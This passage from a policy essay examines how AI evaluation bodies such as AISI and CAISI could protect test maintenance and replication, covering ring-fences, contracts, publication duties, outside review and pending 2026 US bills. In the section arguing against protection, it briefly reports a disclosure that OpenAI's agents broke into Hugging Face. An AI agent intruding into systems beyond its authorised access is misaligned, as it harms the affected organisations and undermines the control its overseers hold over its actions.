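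A ring-fence also slows urgent work. If a company gives AISI one week with an important model, the reserved staff can't help test it. The rule could let a director borrow them and return the hours later, but models now appear so often that the director might never find a quiet month to do so.

### Contracts for maintaining shared tools

A maintenance contract makes it harder to relabel other work as maintenance, because the contractor's staff don't write the body's reports. It also gives the contractor an incentive to do upkeep, since that work earns the next contract. AISI has tried this with Inspect Evals. The maintainers got tests repaired and added, but AISI bought fewer hours than they said they needed, and one contract lasted only three months.

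Other widely used software has had the same trouble. OpenSSL, a free program that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, had roughly one full-time developer when researchers disclosed a serious flaw called Heartbleed in 2014. Technology companies then pledged money for more developers. Germany has since tried to pay for maintenance before a crisis. Its Sovereign Tech Fund, which began in 2022, finances the upkeep of open-source tools such as the data-transfer program curl. The fund shows that a state can buy maintenance as a service, though the failures this prevented are hard to count.

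The main drawback of contracting out is that knowledge moves outside the government. If AISI's own engineers no longer understand the shared tests, they will struggle to judge the contractor's work or replace the contractor. AISI could reduce the risk by keeping one or two engineers on the project and signing three-year contracts instead of three-month ones. Contracts suit upkeep better than replication, because an outside team may not get access to the unreleased model that AISI tested.

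### A duty to publish

If a body must publish its results, politicians can't release only the reports they like, and staff know that outsiders will read their work. A narrow security exception would cover instructions for an attack and faults a company hasn't yet fixed.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics comes close to this model because it releases employment and price figures on dates fixed in advance. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed its commissioner after weak employment figures. The fixed schedule protected the next month's figures, which the bureau still published.

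It didn't fully protect the measurement either. Earlier in 2025 the bureau had stopped collecting consumer prices in a few cities because it lacked resources, but it kept publishing its national index. Under a duty to publish reports on new AI models, staff could likewise publish on time but check the reports less. To help unglamorous work, the duty would have to cover test methods, known errors and failed replications.

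The bill to codify CAISI does much less. Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the director "may" publish an evaluation, but the centre is prohibited from disclosing information that a company provided unless the company agrees. It isn't clear whether this prohibition covers the centre's own test results on a company's unreleased model. If it does, a company could block a report unrelated to security.

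The best argument for such a veto is that CAISI relies on companies to share their models voluntarily, and they may refuse if they can't control what it publishes. A duty to publish could therefore leave CAISI with fewer findings to report. Congress could reduce that risk by protecting trade secrets and requiring the centre to publish only its methods, main results and reasons for any omission.

### Outside scientific review

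Outside reviewers give staff an audience that can appreciate a good benchmark check. Panels from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, have long assessed NIST's laboratories. In 2023 one of their committees reported that leaks, power failures and other faults in NIST's ageing buildings were damaging its research. The committee brought the neglected repairs to Congress's attention but could not fund them.

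The House bill would require less independent scrutiny. CAISI would have to follow the internal review procedures of NIST's laboratories only as far as the director finds "practicable and appropriate". Internal review can catch mistakes in a report, but colleagues would find it hard to tell Congress that their own director has neglected replication.

Good outside reviewers are also scarce. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Many experts work for the companies being tested. Review takes time, so it would suit a yearly check on a few past evaluations better than an urgent warning.

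The ROOT CAUSE Act, a Republican bill, would set up a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The board might find that a faulty test contributed to an incident, but only after the incident had caused harm.

### Arm's-length funders and fixed-term specialists

An arm's-length funder can choose projects without having to give a minister something to announce. ARIA has used that freedom to pay for slow work on mathematical proofs. But scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute used their freedom to explore new subjects, so arm's-length funding probably helps alignment research more than upkeep. Such a funder would need an explicit instruction to pay for replication.

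Distance from politicians also makes coordination harder. According to CNA, a White House official cited problems coordinating with the Commerce Department as the reason for moving CAISI's senior staff closer to the president's advisers. An official who wanted more control would probably give the same reason, but poor coordination does real harm if test results reach decision-makers too late.

Fixed-term posts make it easier to hire people who don't want a government career. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for ambitious research, typically employs programme managers for three to five years. This turnover brings in new ideas and discourages managers from prolonging failing projects. But managers also leave before the work they funded needs maintaining, so permanent staff have to take it over.

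The House bill would let the commerce secretary appoint up to 15 technical experts outside the usual pay rules, at salaries up to the vice president's. The bill doesn't require fixed terms, so CAISI could use some of these posts to keep experienced software engineers. The BRIDGE AI Act, another Republican bill, would start a pilot scheme to bring specialists from companies, universities and national laboratories into the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, but it wouldn't apply to CAISI.

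### What the American proposals would change

Obernolte introduced H.R. 9363, U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), on 18 June with one Democratic and three Republican co-sponsors. The bill would write CAISI into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House science committee approved it unanimously a week later, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

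In 2024 the same committee approved an earlier bill to write the centre into law, also under a new name, but the bill never passed into law. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said at the time that the bill "significantly underfunds" the planned work, according to FedScoop's *Legislation to codify NAIRR, authorize safety body among nine AI bills*.

The new bill would authorise $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032, twice CAISI's recent budget, but Congress would still have to vote for the money each year. The sum is less than the roughly $27 million NIST requested for the centre in 2027. Transformer reports that a House rule barred the committee from exceeding the appropriations committee's ceiling, which was then $20 million. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told the publication that the bill would let CAISI do something similar to its current work, only "a little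 bit better".

In committee, Obernolte proposed $100 million a year and, separately, removing the limit of 15 experts. He withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers. Lofgren would have supported the increase, according to FedScoop, so the idea may survive the change of majority in January. More money would make it easier to afford upkeep. But with the same incentives, a body that splits its staff 94 to 6 would keep that ratio if it grew tenfold, with 940 and 60.

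The Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released on 4 June, would authorise the same $100 million for each year from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The draft would also have CAISI certify the independent organisations that audit large AI developers. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the audits would apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

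Certifying auditors could change the balance of work more than the money would. Applicants would complain about late decisions, so directors would have reason to move staff from research to processing applications. But CAISI would need sound test methods to judge auditors well, which might give benchmark checks more powerful users.

| Proposal | Latest known status | Size or security of the body | Balance of work |
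|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | Approved in committee; not on the House floor by mid-September | Legal basis; $20m a year authorised | Small effect, through measurement research and a yearly report on goals |
| $100m amendment | Withdrawn | Ten times the recent budget | No direct effect |
| Great American AI Act | Draft, since split into separate bills | $100m a year; a new place in the Commerce Department | Adds the certification of auditors |
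| Study of moving CAISI | Optional under H.R. 9363 | Might lead to a new host | Depends on the host |
| American AI Security Act | Introduced on 10 November | Gives compulsory model reviews to the National Security Agency (NSA) | Could free CAISI for work on methods, or leave it with less access |

Two clauses of H.R. 9363 could affect unglamorous work. The bill orders a programme of research to measure AI systems' capabilities and limitations "over time", which would be difficult without maintaining old tests. It also requires a yearly report to Congress on the centre's budget, goals and metrics. Congress could use that report to ask about repairs and replications, but the commerce secretary could fill it with counts of evaluations.

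In June 2026 a White House security memo left CAISI out of its section on AI threats, according to Hindustan Times. The bill would also give the centre's director a place in White House discussions of AI policy and the right to send assessments straight to the National Security Council. This access could make good measurement more useful to the government but also bring the centre more urgent requests.

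Under the committee's text of the bill, the commerce secretary "may" study moving CAISI out of NIST, although Transformer describes the bill as calling for such a study. The study would consider moving CAISI elsewhere in the Commerce Department or making it a separate agency there. Some lawmakers have discussed the departments of Energy, War or State instead, because Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth can conflict with safety. The Energy Department may be the best of these for maintaining large tests, because it has supercomputers and scientists experienced in national security work. At any new host, though, CAISI could lose daily contact with NIST's measurement experts.

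Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would require companies to give the NSA access to powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and a company could release the model if the government missed the deadline. Such a deadline gives staff a strong reason to finish current tests before checking earlier ones.

None of these bills had become law by late November. Obernolte said in September that the parts of his package could go to a combined House vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Republicans still hoped to pass it before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported on 24 November. If they fail, supporters will have to reintroduce the bills.

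Democrats will then control both chambers. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill that took over the draft's safety rules for developers, and may proceed without Obernolte.

### The case against protection

A protected body may keep doing work the public no longer needs. In January 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that CAISI should concentrate on standards, because NIST is good at them. Within months, the government's most urgent question was whether new models could carry out cyberattacks. If Congress had reserved most of CAISI's staff for standards in January, the centre would have had fewer people to work on that question. Politicians would have chosen the wrong priority, so the example also gives reason to doubt their foresight.

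Ring-fenced budgets can protect work that researchers enjoy but that is no longer useful, such as perfecting a benchmark that every strong model already passes. Governments can limit this by ending each protected project unless its users ask for it to continue. Replications have no regular users, so a scientific panel would need to request their continuation.

A body may also need visible results to survive. Critics of the Office of Technology Assessment complained that its careful reports arrived too late for the votes they were meant to inform, and its legal basis didn't save it when Congress wanted to cut spending. When Obernolte argued for more money for CAISI in July 2026, he cited that week's disclosure that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Members of Congress are more likely to fund a centre that can explain such an event to them than one that has spent the year improving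 its statistical methods.

This objection is much stronger against a large ring-fence than a small one. In the example of 100 staff, requiring at least 20 to do unglamorous work lowers the funder's credit by 2.4%, from 103.1 to 100.6. If the funder also cut staff by 2.4%, public value would still be 132.8, compared with 121.3 without the rule. The body would have to lose about 21 people before the ring-fence left the public worse off. A funder might react that harshly if a missed report embarrassed a minister, so a director with a ring-fence would still need to keep enough people on the reports ministers most want.
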